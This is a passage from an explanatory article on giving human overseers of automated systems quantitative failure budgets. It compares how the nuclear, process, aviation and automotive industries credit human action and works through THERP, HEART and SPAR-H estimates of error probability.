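# Allocating quantitative failure budgets to human oversight of automated systems

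## What is a failure budget for a human overseer?

A failure budget is the highest failure probability or rate that one part of a system can have if the whole system is to meet its safety target. Engineers of chemical plants, reactors and aircraft start with the frequency of harm that they and their regulators will tolerate, then divide it among the sensors, valves, software and procedures that keep a fault from causing an accident. Often one of these parts is a human overseer, who must notice and stop hazardous actions by an automated system and so has a failure budget too. With a budget of 0.1, the overseer may fail to stop one hazardous action in ten.

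The practice is decades old in the process and nuclear industries, but AI researchers have only begun to adopt it. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) reports that the AI community has done little work to adapt general system safety engineering techniques. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes human oversight as a control and safety layer within a larger risk-management structure, since oversight cannot deal with every risk. If oversight is such a layer, we can ask how often it fails and what failure rate is acceptable.

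### From tolerable harm to a probability of failure

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as excess pressure in a vessel. A demand is an occasion when a human or technical safeguard is needed, and the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that the safeguard then fails. An overseer's PFD, or miss probability, is the chance that the overseer lets a hazardous action through when one occurs.

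The arithmetic that links these terms appears in IEC 61508, the international standard for safety systems built on electrical, electronic and programmable equipment. Brown (2000), in *Determination of Safety Requirements for Safety-Related Protection and Control Systems*, explains it from the standpoint of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. Engineers first estimate how often the hazardous event would happen with no protection in place. They then settle how often it may happen. The standard gives no figure for this, and Brown lists the inputs: regulators' guidance, the law, industry norms, expert advice, and the concerns of the people exposed to the danger. Dividing the tolerable frequency by the unprotected frequency gives the PFD that the protection must achieve:

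PFD = tolerable frequency ÷ unprotected frequency

If a vessel would burst once in ten years without protection, and the plant's operator will tolerate one burst in a thousand years, the protection needs a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.001 ÷ 0.1, or 0.01. The inverse of the PFD, here 100, is the risk reduction factor. IEC 61508 sorts PFDs into four safety integrity levels (SILs), and the methods it recommends for avoiding and controlling design faults depend on the level.

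| Safety integrity level | PFD | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |

These bands apply to safeguards that face a demand no more than about once a year. For safeguards that face more frequent demands, the standard replaces the PFD with a rate of dangerous failures per hour. Brown described the 1998 edition. In 2025 the IEC circulated a draft third edition of the standard's definitions for a vote.

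SIL 1 is the lowest safety integrity level. HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* uses the term "sub-SIL" for functions below it, which reduce risk by a factor of ten or less. A safeguard with a PFD of 0.1 is in this category.

This scheme covers people as well as equipment. Omron's *What Is A Safety-Related System In The Context Of IEC 61508?* (2025) describes a safety-related system as the hardware, software and human elements that a safety function needs. Separate technical guidance from HSE states that where the function requires an operator to act, the operator is part of the safety-related system and contributes significantly to its PFD. But the detailed requirements of IEC 61508 concern electrical and programmable equipment, and Brown notes that the standard assumes engineers will find methods for other kinds of safeguard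 elsewhere. An engineer can therefore allocate a failure budget to a person under the standard, but must look outside it for a way to show that the person meets that budget.

### Gates, and the controller example

Engineers analyze how several safeguards combine by drawing a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an unwanted event into combinations of failures. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) set out the method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Fault Tree Handbook*, which NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) calls the leading technical source on it. The two main kinds of gate connecting events in the tree are AND and OR gates. The event above an AND gate happens only if every failure below it happens, so the probabilities multiply if the failures are independent. The event above an OR gate happens if any failure below it happens. For two independent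 failures with probabilities p and q, the probability of that event is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), which is close to p + q when both are small.

Suppose that an automated controller issues one hazardous command a year. The operator of the plant will tolerate harm 0.001 times a year, or once in a thousand years on average. An interlock, a device that blocks commands outside set limits, has a PFD of 0.01. An overseer also watches the commands and can cancel them. Harm requires a hazardous command AND a failed interlock AND a miss by the overseer, so:

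1 per year × 0.01 × miss probability ≤ 0.001 per year

The miss probability may therefore be at most 0.1, and this is the overseer's failure budget.

The overseer's budget depends on quantities the overseer does not control. If the controller issued ten hazardous commands a year, the same calculation would give the overseer a budget of 0.01, which HSE regards as the best an operator can achieve under exceptionally careful arrangements. If the plant had no overseer, the interlock alone would need a PFD of 0.001. Other divisions would also meet the target, such as an interlock at 0.02 with an overseer at 0.05. Brown's reason for using more than one layer is that each can be less reliable than a single layer would have to be, and that the failure of one does not by itself cause the accident. Brown adds that the advantage is greatest when the failure of one layer does not make another more likely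 to fail.

A designer could also relax everyone's budget by claiming that the controller rarely issues a hazardous command. But under IEC 61508, engineers may not claim fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or roughly one in eleven years of continuous running, unless they have built the control system itself to the standard.

The overseer's failure budget of 0.1 has to cover more than inattention, because a hazardous command gets past the overseer if the alarm fails to sound or the person fails to respond correctly in time. An alarm with a PFD of 0.01 would leave about 0.09 for the person. The exact OR-gate result for these two values is 0.0991, so adding them slightly overestimates the probability of failure. This is why HSE requires supporting equipment such as alarm systems to have the necessary integrity too.

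Recent work on AI also divides failure budgets by addition. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes "risk budgeting" for the vision system that triggers emergency braking in a car. It starts from an aerospace figure of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour and splits this among the ways the system can fail, weighting each share by how often the car meets the relevant conditions. The weighted shares must sum to no more than the total, so the system may fail fairly often in conditions that the car seldom meets. Similarly, an overseer's permitted miss probability can be high only because hazardous commands are rare and something else usually stops them.

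### Allocation from above, estimation from below

The calculation for the controller starts with tolerable harm and works down to what the overseer must achieve, without using any facts about an actual overseer. The 0.1 is what remains of the target after accounting for the controller and the interlock.

Estimation works in the opposite direction from allocation, starting with the task and ending with a failure probability. Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods for identifying human errors and estimating their probabilities. An analyst studies a task and the conditions in which somebody performs it to estimate the human error probability (HEP), the chance that a person fails at that task in those conditions. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) gives the range of such estimates as 0.00001 to 1, with nominal values of about 0.001 to 0.01 for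 skilled actions. These nominal values are for performing a practised task and do not automatically apply to noticing that a machine has done something wrong.

The budget is a requirement and the HEP is a prediction, and a design is acceptable only if the prediction is no higher than the requirement. Suppose an analyst estimated that the overseer in the example would miss three hazardous commands in ten. The designer could then improve the overseer's working conditions and have the analyst estimate again, make hazardous commands rarer, or reduce the interlock's failure probability from 0.01 to about 0.0033. If the designer entered 0.1 in the fault tree anyway, the calculation would meet the target, but the plant would be three times as dangerous as the target allows.

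*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes both directions for an aircraft warning system. A camera and a neural network detect No Entry signs while the aircraft taxis, and the system alerts the crew if they approach a restricted area. The safety assessment classes loss of the alert as a minor failure, for which aviation guidance allows a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The engineers work down a fault tree to allocate 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs that the learned component misses, then halve this because an average flight encounters two signs. They then work back up the tree, combining the budgets of all the components to check that the probability of the top-level failure does not exceed its target.

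In this assessment, pilots watching for signs are the primary barrier, and the alert is an extra layer in case they are distracted. That arrangement influences how severe the assessors consider the loss of the alert to be, and the severity determines the target. The target therefore depends on a judgement about human reliability even before anyone divides it.

In practice, the budget is often set first and the estimate made much later, if at all. Boring notes that analysts have mostly applied human reliability analysis to existing plants and have seldom used it in early design, when engineers decide how reliable each part must be. The budget and the estimate should be compared in the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This comparison may not be possible if the safety case gives too little detail about the oversight. *Lessons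 from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raised that objection to one AI system's safety case.

### Two assumptions in the sum

Multiplying 0.01 by 0.1 is valid only if the overseer's misses are independent of the other failures, meaning that the overseer is no more likely to miss a hazardous command when the interlock has failed than when it has worked. A power fault that disables the interlock and blanks the overseer's screen would violate this condition. Engineers call such a fault a common cause, and they call the degree to which one failure makes another more likely dependence. With enough dependence, the second safeguard adds almost no protection.

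The calculation also assumes that the miss probability stays at or below 0.1 on a quiet afternoon and during a flood of alarms, in the first month of service and in the tenth year. An average of 0.1 would be enough if hazardous commands were spread evenly across the hours when overseers perform well and the hours when they perform badly. If the commands cluster in the bad hours, the calculation should use the miss probability for those hours. The miss probability can also change through adaptation, in which an automated system's behaviour changes in response to what overseers accept or reject.

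Radpour (2026) relies on both assumptions in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, which objects to calling an AI laboratory assistant unsafe because it identifies fewer than 70% of hazards. A researcher who spots 80% of hazards misses 20%, and an assistant that spots 70% misses 30%. If the misses are unrelated, both overlook the same hazard only 6% of the time. For a tired researcher on a night shift, Radpour lowers the researcher's detection rate to 50%, which raises the chance that both miss a hazard to 15%.

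These figures are projections from assumed accuracies, not measurements of pairs at work. Radpour treats the errors as largely uncorrelated because language models do not suffer fatigue or tunnel vision. That is reasonable for lapses of attention, but it does not cover hazards that are hard for anyone to recognise. If the assistant missed every hazard that the rested researcher misses, the joint figure would stay at 20%. Radpour concedes that the most dangerous errors are correlated ones, as when people defer uncritically to a wrong output, and wants benchmarks to measure the correlation. The night-shift row is relevant to the other assumption, because one person's miss probability more than doubles between two rows of the table.

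### People as components

The idea of assigning a person a failure probability began in weapons work. Boring traces human reliability analysis (HRA) to efforts in the 1950s to make weapons reliable, and its first formal method to 1962, when Alan Swain presented the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) at a symposium of the Human Factors Society. Through the 1960s, Swain and colleagues at Sandia Laboratories collected data on human performance, mainly to support the assembly of nuclear weapons. The method was first applied to nuclear power in a 1975 US reactor safety study and took its final form in a 1983 handbook.

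Fault trees explain much of the appeal of assigning failure probabilities to people. Each event at the bottom of a tree needs a probability, whether it involves a pump or an operator. Engineering knowledge provides the pump's probability, and human reliability analysis (HRA) provided one for the operator, so the calculation could treat the two as if they were alike.

Adhikari, Bayley and colleagues (2009) reviewed the field for a British research project in *Human Reliability Analysis*. They objected that early analysts treated an operator much like a microchip or a load-bearing beam, and sorted failures into omissions and unintended actions. This approach leaves out stress, emotion, group behaviour and organisational culture. It also overlooks how people contribute to safety, since an operator can improvise a recovery that no designer planned.

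Their most damaging point for a failure budget is that human behaviour can link barriers that designers meant to be independent. At Chernobyl, in their account, pressure to complete an experiment within a fixed time put operators under stress, and their actions then compromised several barriers together. At the Sellafield reprocessing plant in Britain, signs of a leak were available for months before its discovery in 2005, but staff explained them away because they believed the plant was practically free of error. Their confidence in the other safeguards made them less effective as a safeguard themselves. Case studies like these show that human behaviour can link barriers, but an engineer cannot use them to work out how much to add to a particular human error probability.

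A simpler objection, from a U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission training presentation, is that people have no equivalent of equipment's break-in period, useful life and wear-out period. Human reliability rises and falls within a single day.

HRA's defenders reply that the early methods were less crude than this suggests. Boring points out that the 1983 handbook already discussed cognition, context and mistaken actions, and that THERP adjusted for both dependence and performance-shaping factors, which are conditions such as time pressure or poor displays that raise or lower an HEP. Adhikari and colleagues also want to keep the analysis. They think it is most useful for helping designers find and rank the places where people may fail, and they distrust it most when it is used to calculate an overall failure probability for a licensing decision, which is the use that a failure budget requires.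 Swain told Boring in 2008 that he had never meant the handbook's tables to be final, and that he was disappointed by the failure to gather more hard data on human error.

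## What credit do different industries give to human action?

Regulators had to assess plants and aircraft whose designs relied on people to act, without the data on human error that Swain wanted. Someone had to decide how far a safety calculation could rely on those people. Engineers use the term "credit" for the reduction in calculated risk that a designer may claim because a person is there to respond. British nuclear inspectors expect a separate failure probability for each operator action. Process plants mostly use a standard failure probability of 0.1. The US aviation regulator declines to put any probability on crew error, while carmakers ask what share of drivers could cope with the hazard.

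### Nuclear plants

A nuclear plant's risk model combines fault trees with event trees, which follow a fault forward through the success or failure of each safeguard. The International Atomic Energy Agency advises analysts to include operator errors in both kinds of tree and to estimate a probability for each error. In the United States the practice goes back to the 1975 reactor safety study.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explains what it expects of these estimates in *Human Reliability Analysis* (2022), a guide for its inspectors. ONR wants licensees to look for three types of human error. Type A errors happen before any fault, such as when a technician disables a safeguard by miscalibrating a sensor. Type B errors start a fault. Type C errors are failures to respond once a fault has begun, such as when the overseer in the controller example misses a hazardous command. The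 analysis in that example would also have to cover the technician who services the interlock, because a type A error there would let more hazardous commands reach the overseer.

An operator's action can count as a safety measure only if the operator has enough time, enough information to diagnose the fault and suitable training. Existing plants also need written procedures and assurance that staff follow them. Even if an action meets these conditions, analysts must derive its HEP from a study of the task rather than use a standard figure. They break the task into steps, look for possible errors at each, assess the performance-shaping factors, and compare the time the steps take with the time available. ONR has more confidence in a walkthrough of the real plant than in a tabletop discussion using design drawings. For novel, high-hazard work, it may want trials in a realistic simulation. It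 is wary of HEPs based only on incident records, because staff may under-report their failures.

If one accident sequence contains several human actions, the analyst replaces the individual HEPs with conditional ones, because a person who has already made one mistake is more likely to make the next. The analyst then applies a lower limit to the combined HEP for the sequence. ONR is also concerned that operators who expect automatic protection to deal with a fault may respond late or not at all, so analysts should identify the actions that over-reliance could make less dependable. In the controller example, they would have to ask whether the overseer watches less closely because the interlock is there.

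Some licensees try to avoid this work by setting every HEP to 1, as if the operators always failed, and showing that the plant still meets its risk target. ONR does not accept this as a reason to skip the analysis. British law requires licensees to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable, and a licensee who has assumed total human failure has not looked for reasonably practicable ways to make failure rarer. Such a calculation can also be used to justify poor design of controls and tasks. ONR expects evidence that the action is feasible before a number is assigned. The resulting credit is more sensitive to an overseer's real working conditions than any fixed figure could be, but it also depends on the analyst's skill.

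### Process plants

Chemical and oil companies need to assess large numbers of accident scenarios, and a full task analysis for every alarm would be slow. Many use layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a simplified calculation that multiplies the frequency of an initiating event, such as a stuck valve, by the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of each independent protection layer. A layer counts as independent only if it works regardless of what started the accident. An operator who responds to an alarm can be one of these layers.

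The International Society of Automation (ISA) defines an alarm as a signal of a malfunction or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response" (Fialkowski, Garcia and Sands, 2016, *Getting the most from your safety alarms*). A safety alarm also has a figure, usually a power of ten, for how much the response reduces risk.

Human action is usually credited with a tenfold reduction in risk. *Control systems*, from the regulator HSE, gives 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action. A company can claim HSE's best case of 0.01 only if it takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and keeps those arrangements under review. HSE presents 0.1 as an assumption and gives no experiment or derivation for it. The figure is practical because it is round and quick to apply, and pessimistic enough that an optimistic designer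 has little reason to dispute it.

The figure is also a regulatory boundary. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* divides alarm functions at a PFD of 0.1. At 0.1 or above, the function is low-integrity and has lighter requirements. Below 0.1, it becomes part of a safety instrumented system and comes under IEC 61511, the process industry's functional safety standard, which allows an operator to be part of such a system. *Safety Related Alarm*, from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA), a British industry body, applies the same threshold to the whole function, including the operator's action.

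For a claim better than 0.1, HSE refers companies to EEMUA's alarm guide. The alarm system needs a reliability of SIL 1 or 2, and it must be independent of the process control system unless that system is itself safety-related. Each alarm needs a written response that is "simple, obvious and invariant", and the operator needs training in that response. The alarm must have the highest priority, look different from other alarms and stay visible while it is active. The company must also state and verify the operator workload and performance it assumes.

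A human response often loses credit because it is not independent of the error that starts the accident. *Human IPLs and HEP IPLs* (2026), from the process-safety consultancy Process Improvement Institute, includes a plant where pumps draw liquid from storage spheres and an operator must switch spheres before one runs low. In the accident scenario, the operator switches too late. The analysts gave no credit for the level indicator and its low-level alarm, although the plant inspected them every year, because the operator relies on the same indicator to decide when to switch. They did list a second low-level alarm, driven by a transmitter in the safety system, as a possible human layer of protection, since it would leave more than 60 minutes to act. The separate transmitter solves only part of the problem, because the person who answers the second alarm may well be the one who overlooked the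 level in the first place.

An operator needs enough time to notice an alarm, work out what it means, choose a response and carry it out before the plant passes the point of no return. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from the regulator HSE, tells companies to set alarm levels so that operators can finish a defined response before conditions escalate. Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA and Human Factors* (2010) adds that the person must be physically capable of the action, and that operators are almost always busy with other tasks when an alarm sounds. Its most demanding condition is that a site control the relevant human factors over the long term, and equally well in whichever mode of operation the analysis covers. A figure based on normal running may not apply to a crew worn out by weeks of overtime.

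Companies can collect their own evidence for the credit. Process Improvement Institute's *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2017) recommends alarm drills and simulations at set intervals, as a plant tests a valve. *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?* (2022) points out that some responses need two operators to act correctly, and that operators must know they are part of the safety system. An operator who thinks of an alarm as just another nuisance has no reason to treat it as the barrier the company's analysts are counting on.

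### Airliners

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires failures with more severe effects to be less likely. A catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", which means a probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and no single failure may cause it.

FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B, 2024) traces that figure to a failure budget from British work on Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems, which left a systems budget of 10⁻⁷ per hour. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share. The systems budget did not cover accidents with other causes. An accident in which a pilot fails to respond to a system failure is harder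 to classify, because both the system and the pilot contributed to it.

The FAA states in paragraph 5.3.5 of its circular that quantitative assessments of crew or maintenance error "are not currently considered feasible". If the crew can recognise the failure indications and the required actions do not cause excessive workload, the manufacturer may treat those actions as "satisfactorily accomplished" in the analysis. The circular describes one acceptable means of compliance, and manufacturers can propose another.

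The effect on the arithmetic is easy to miss, because no zero appears anywhere in the paragraph. Suppose that a system failure becomes catastrophic if the crew receive no alert or fail to act on one. When both probabilities are small:

catastrophe rate ≈ system failure rate × (alert failure probability + crew miss probability)

If the manufacturer assumes that the crew always acts on the alert, the crew miss probability is zero. With a system failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour and a 10⁻⁴ probability that the alert is not working, the combined rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour, which meets the target. The FAA uses these two values in its example of how a pair of failures can reach 10⁻⁹. If the crew in fact missed one alert in a hundred, the rate would be about 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the target, and nearly all of the risk would come from missed alerts, which the calculation leaves out.

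In the earlier version of *System Design and Analysis* (25.1309-1A, 1988), the FAA reasoned that nobody could quantify crew error, so reasonable tasks were those for which "full credit can be taken". The 2024 version drops that phrase but still lets manufacturers take credit for crew action in quantitative assessments. It also lists pilot response time among the factors manufacturers should consider, following an instruction from Congress after the 737 MAX accidents.

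In exchange for the zero, the FAA asks the manufacturer to verify three things:

- The system actually provides the indication, with sensors and logic that detect the situation in every flight phase, operating condition and environment.
- The crew will in fact recognise the indication.
- The crew can reasonably be expected to complete the required action correctly and in time.

Engineers, pilots and human factors specialists carry out this review. They draw on service experience and consider what would happen if the crew acted wrongly or not at all. In complex situations they may need to confirm the result in a simulator or in flight. If the crew could not manage the action satisfactorily, the manufacturer must change the task or the system. To receive credit, the action must also require no exceptional skill or strength and must not endanger the crew's other safety duties. An action that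 fails these tests receives no credit, which amounts to a miss probability of 1, and the method has no intermediate values.

This concession does not extend to equipment. The review of crew actions may assume that the alert works, but the manufacturer must account for the alert failing elsewhere in the analysis. If a failure would be catastrophic without an alert, the combination of that failure and a failed alert must be extremely improbable. The FAA also says that manufacturers should not use crew action in place of appropriate system design, and that assessments of integrated systems should consider over-reliance on the crew.

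There is a reasonable case for this approach. A manufacturer who could enter an HEP might choose a convenient one to justify keeping a confusing warning in the cockpit. Under the FAA's method, the manufacturer has to fix the warning. ONR wants HEPs but worries about the same misuse. The FAA's approach is weaker when a design relies on many crew actions. If five actions are necessary and each has an independent 1% chance of failure, at least one will fail almost 5% of the time, yet a calculation that assumes all five succeed gives the same result as it would for a design that needs none. The FAA notes that the number of failure conditions may affect how well a crew performs, but the calculation doesn't account for this.

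### Cars

Carmakers give credit for the driver's actions at an earlier stage, when they decide how rigorously to engineer a component. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, engineers rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter) and controllability. According to *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the standard defines controllability by whether the driver can avoid a specified harm by reacting in time. Controllability classes run from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

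The combined ratings give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, the strictest. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that ASIL D applies when the ratings add up to the maximum of 10 (severity 3, exposure 4 and controllability 3). If drivers can control the event well enough for class C2, the sum falls to 9 and ASIL D no longer applies. The driver's ability therefore relaxes the requirements on the machine, even though the calculation doesn't use a human error probability.

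According to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, an annex to the standard describes controllability class C2 as an event in which at least 90% of drivers or other road users can usually avoid harm. C3 therefore covers events that fewer than 90% could handle, and the milder classes require a higher percentage than C2. These definitions are not binding, so engineers have considerable discretion in applying them.

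The 90% in C2 describes a population of drivers, so it does not mean that each driver has a miss probability of 0.1 or less, despite its close resemblance to the process industry's figure. It would fit a group in which every driver fails one time in ten, but also a group in which nine drivers never fail and the tenth always does. The difference hardly matters for a car sold to the public, since the manufacturer cannot choose who drives it. Plant managers with one overseer per shift need to know which kind of overseer they have. The word "usually" makes the figure even less precise.

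The standard also assumes an average driver who is in suitable condition and has had ordinary driver training. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) describes the test as the probability that a representative driver keeps or regains control, or that other road users nearby can act to prevent the accident. Engineers make this judgement as if the component had no internal safety mechanisms to catch the fault.

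The credit disappears once the driver stops watching the road. From automation level 3, at which the car drives itself under some conditions, the controllability rating generally rises to C3, because the person in the seat may be unable to exert any control. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) explains that high ASIL requirements then apply both to the automated driving system and to the older parts it relies on, such as brakes and steering, whose designers assumed that a driver would compensate for faults. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* proposes keeping controllability for highly automated cars but applying it to the system's own fallback capability and to how well other road users can predict the car's behaviour. The part of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) that contains the hazard analysis is marked for revision.

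### One overseer under four rules

The table below applies each industry's rules to the same person in the controller example, which has one hazardous command a year, an interlock and an alarm that each have a PFD of 0.01, and a target of 0.001 harmful events a year. None of these industries wrote its rules for this plant, and the aviation and automotive rules fit it especially loosely, but the comparison shows how much the choice of rule matters.

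| Rule | Treatment of the overseer | Calculated harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | HEP from task analysis, for example 0.3 | 0.0031 |
| Process, typical credit | Miss probability of 0.1 | 0.0011 |
| Process, best credit | Miss probability of 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| Aviation, action verified | Action counted as accomplished | 0.0001 |
| Process or aviation, conditions not met | No credit | 0.01 |
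| Cars | Controllability class, such as C2 | No frequency calculated |

Under the nuclear rule the answer depends on what the analyst finds. The 0.3 in the table is the poor estimate imagined earlier.

The typical process-industry credit narrowly misses the target, because the alarm can fail as well as the person. If the 0.1 covered the alarm and the person together, the plant would meet the target exactly. But if the alarm took its signal from the same controller that issued the hazardous command, a LOPA team would probably refuse the credit because the alarm would not be independent, and the calculated harm would rise to ten times the target.

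Aviation's rule produces the lowest figure in the table, even though its regulator considers human error impossible to quantify. If the verified overseer missed one command in ten, actual harm would be about eleven times the calculated value. The plant would then slightly exceed its harm target, even though the calculated value was a tenth of that target.

An automotive engineer would ask whether nine in ten typical overseers could usually cancel the hazardous command in time, ignoring the interlock if it counted as an internal safety mechanism. If they could, the engineer could design the controller less rigorously. If the overseer was free to look away, the engineer would put the hazard in class C3, and the controller would have to be safe without the overseer's help.

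The rules also differ in how they credit improvements to oversight. Suppose a better display cut the overseer's miss probability from 0.1 to 0.05. A nuclear analyst could enter the new figure directly, which would lower the calculated harm to about 0.0006 a year. A process plant could claim credit for the improvement only by bringing the whole alarm function up to SIL 1. In the aviation calculation, the overseer's miss probability was already zero, so the display would not change the result.

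## How is a human error probability calculated?

In the controller example, an HEP of 0.3 stood in for whatever a nuclear analyst might find. A real analyst would arrive at the figure in stages:

1. Break the overseer's task into steps (task analysis).
2. Identify the errors that could happen at each step.
3. Take a base rate for each error from a published method.
4. Adjust the rate for performance-shaping factors.
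5. Allow for recovery, which means that somebody notices the error and corrects it in time.
6. Enter the result in the fault tree.

The methods differ mostly in where they get their base rates and how they adjust them.

### Listing the errors

Suppose an alarm sounds as the controller issues a hazardous command, and the command takes effect 21 minutes later. The overseer has to notice the alarm, compare the command with the state of the plant, recognise the hazard and press a cancel button. Working out what is wrong takes about 20 minutes, and the analyst allows one more minute for pressing the button, so the overseer has no time to spare.

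At each step, the analyst looks for ways the overseer could fail to act or act wrongly. The overseer could overlook the alarm, mistake the hazardous command for a routine one, or cancel the wrong command. Cancelling a harmless command is also an error, and it needs its own place in the fault tree if interrupting the process is dangerous.

Some methods start only after this stage. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains how to estimate the probability of an error but assumes that the analyst has already identified it. The calculated risk excludes any error that nobody has identified.

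### THERP

THERP treats a task as a sequence of small actions, and the analyst looks up an error rate for each one in the handbook's tables. Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, cite many of these rates, including the following:

| Error | THERP rate |
|---|---|
| Responding wrongly to a single alarm | 0.0001 |
| Responding wrongly to three alarms at once | 0.001 |
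| Responding wrongly to six alarms at once | 0.005 |
| Choosing the wrong valve when labels are clear | 0.001 |
| Choosing the wrong valve when labels are unclear | 0.01 |
| Failing to diagnose an abnormal event within 20 minutes | 0.1 |
| Failing to diagnose it within 30 minutes | 0.01 |
| Failing to diagnose it within an hour | 0.001 |

The analyst then draws an event tree, which splits at each step into a success branch and a failure branch. The success branch leads to the next step. The probability on each branch is conditional on everything earlier on the path.

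Three of the handbook's rates fit the overseer reasonably well. They are 0.0001 for a single alarm, 0.1 for a diagnosis within 20 minutes, and 0.001 for operating the wrong control in a clearly laid out group. The overseer succeeds only by getting all three steps right, so the probability of failure is:

1 − (0.9999 × 0.9 × 0.999) ≈ 0.101

The analyst then adjusts the HEP for working conditions. THERP doubles the error rate for a skilled operator performing a step-by-step task under a heavy load. If that applies here, the overseer's HEP rises to about 0.20.

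To account for recovery, the analyst adds a branch leading from a failure back to success. If a shift supervisor would catch half of the overseer's wrong diagnoses, the HEP falls back to about 0.10. THERP's adjustment for dependence would reduce this benefit if the supervisor tended to make the same mistakes as the overseer.

Nearly all of the overseer's HEP comes from the diagnosis. THERP is most detailed about the part of the task where this overseer is least likely to fail. Its handbook distinguishes between many kinds of switch, label and meter, but the diagnosis rates in its table vary only with time. An overseer who has to spot a blatantly wrong valve position therefore starts from the same diagnosis error rate of 0.1 as one who has to find a subtle fault in a long series of commands.

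The event tree is still useful to a designer, because it shows which step contributes most to the risk. Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* describes the method as a way to recognise equipment, procedures and plant policies that are likely to cause errors, as well as to calculate risk. But a THERP analysis takes a lot of time and training. Swain produced a simplified version in 1987, and other developers looked for methods that did not need a table entry for every action.

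### HEART

The British ergonomist Jeremy Williams developed a quicker method in the 1980s, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART). The analyst chooses one generic description for the whole task, and each description has a nominal error rate. A totally unfamiliar task performed at speed has a rate of 0.55, and a routine, highly practised task that needs little skill has a rate of 0.02.

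The analyst then goes through a list of 38 error-producing conditions. Each has a multiplier, which is the most that the condition could raise the error rate. Since a condition is rarely present at full strength, the analyst also judges what proportion of the full effect applies, from 0 to 1. The adjustment for each condition is:

(multiplier − 1) × assessed proportion + 1

A proportion of 0 gives an adjustment of 1, which leaves the rate unchanged, and a proportion of 1 gives the full multiplier. The HEP is the nominal rate multiplied by the adjustments for all the conditions that apply.

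Suppose the analyst treats the overseer's task as routine, with a rate of 0.02. Shortage of time has a multiplier of 11, and at a proportion of 0.4 its adjustment is 10 × 0.4 + 1, or 5. The overseer sees a hazardous command only about once a year, so unfamiliarity matters too. Its multiplier is 17, and at a proportion of 0.1 its adjustment is 16 × 0.1 + 1, or 2.6. The HEP is then:

0.02 × 5 × 2.6 = 0.26

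The analyst guesses both proportions, and HEART provides no way to measure them. If the analyst had put unfamiliarity at 0.3 instead of 0.1, the HEP would have been 0.58.

The choice of task description can matter even more. HEART's lowest nominal rate, 0.00002, is for responding correctly to a system command with the help of an automated supervisory system that interprets the state of the plant accurately. This description applies only when the automation is right, so it does not fit an overseer who is there to catch the automation's errors, even one with a modern display.

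The formula can also give values above 1, which are not valid probabilities. With both conditions at full strength, it would give the overseer an HEP of 3.74.

### The overseer in SPAR-H

The Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis method (SPAR-H) simplifies the task further than HEART does. Its developers released the first version in 1995 for NRC analysts who had to assess risk quickly. It divides activity into only two types, diagnosis and action. Diagnosis includes all the mental work, from interpreting readings to deciding to act, and has a nominal HEP of 0.01. Action means carrying out the decision, such as pressing a button, and has a nominal HEP of 0.001. Whaley and colleagues want analysts to include both unless they can justify leaving one out.

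The analyst then rates eight performance-shaping factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics (including displays), fitness for duty, and work processes. Most ratings have a multiplier. For example, misleading instruments multiply the HEP by 50, and good ones halve it. A factor's multiplier stays at 1 unless the analyst has enough information to judge the factor and believes it drives performance in this case.

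Three factors count against the overseer's diagnosis:

- Time is "barely adequate", because the time available equals the time required. The multiplier is 10.
- Stress is high, because the alarm is unexpected and the command threatens the plant. The multiplier is 2.
- The diagnosis is moderately complex, with several variables and some ambiguity. The multiplier is 2.

Together these multiply the nominal rate by 40, which gives 0.01 × 40, or 0.4. SPAR-H has a correction to keep such products below 1:

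HEP = (nominal HEP × combined multiplier) ÷ (nominal HEP × (combined multiplier − 1) + 1)

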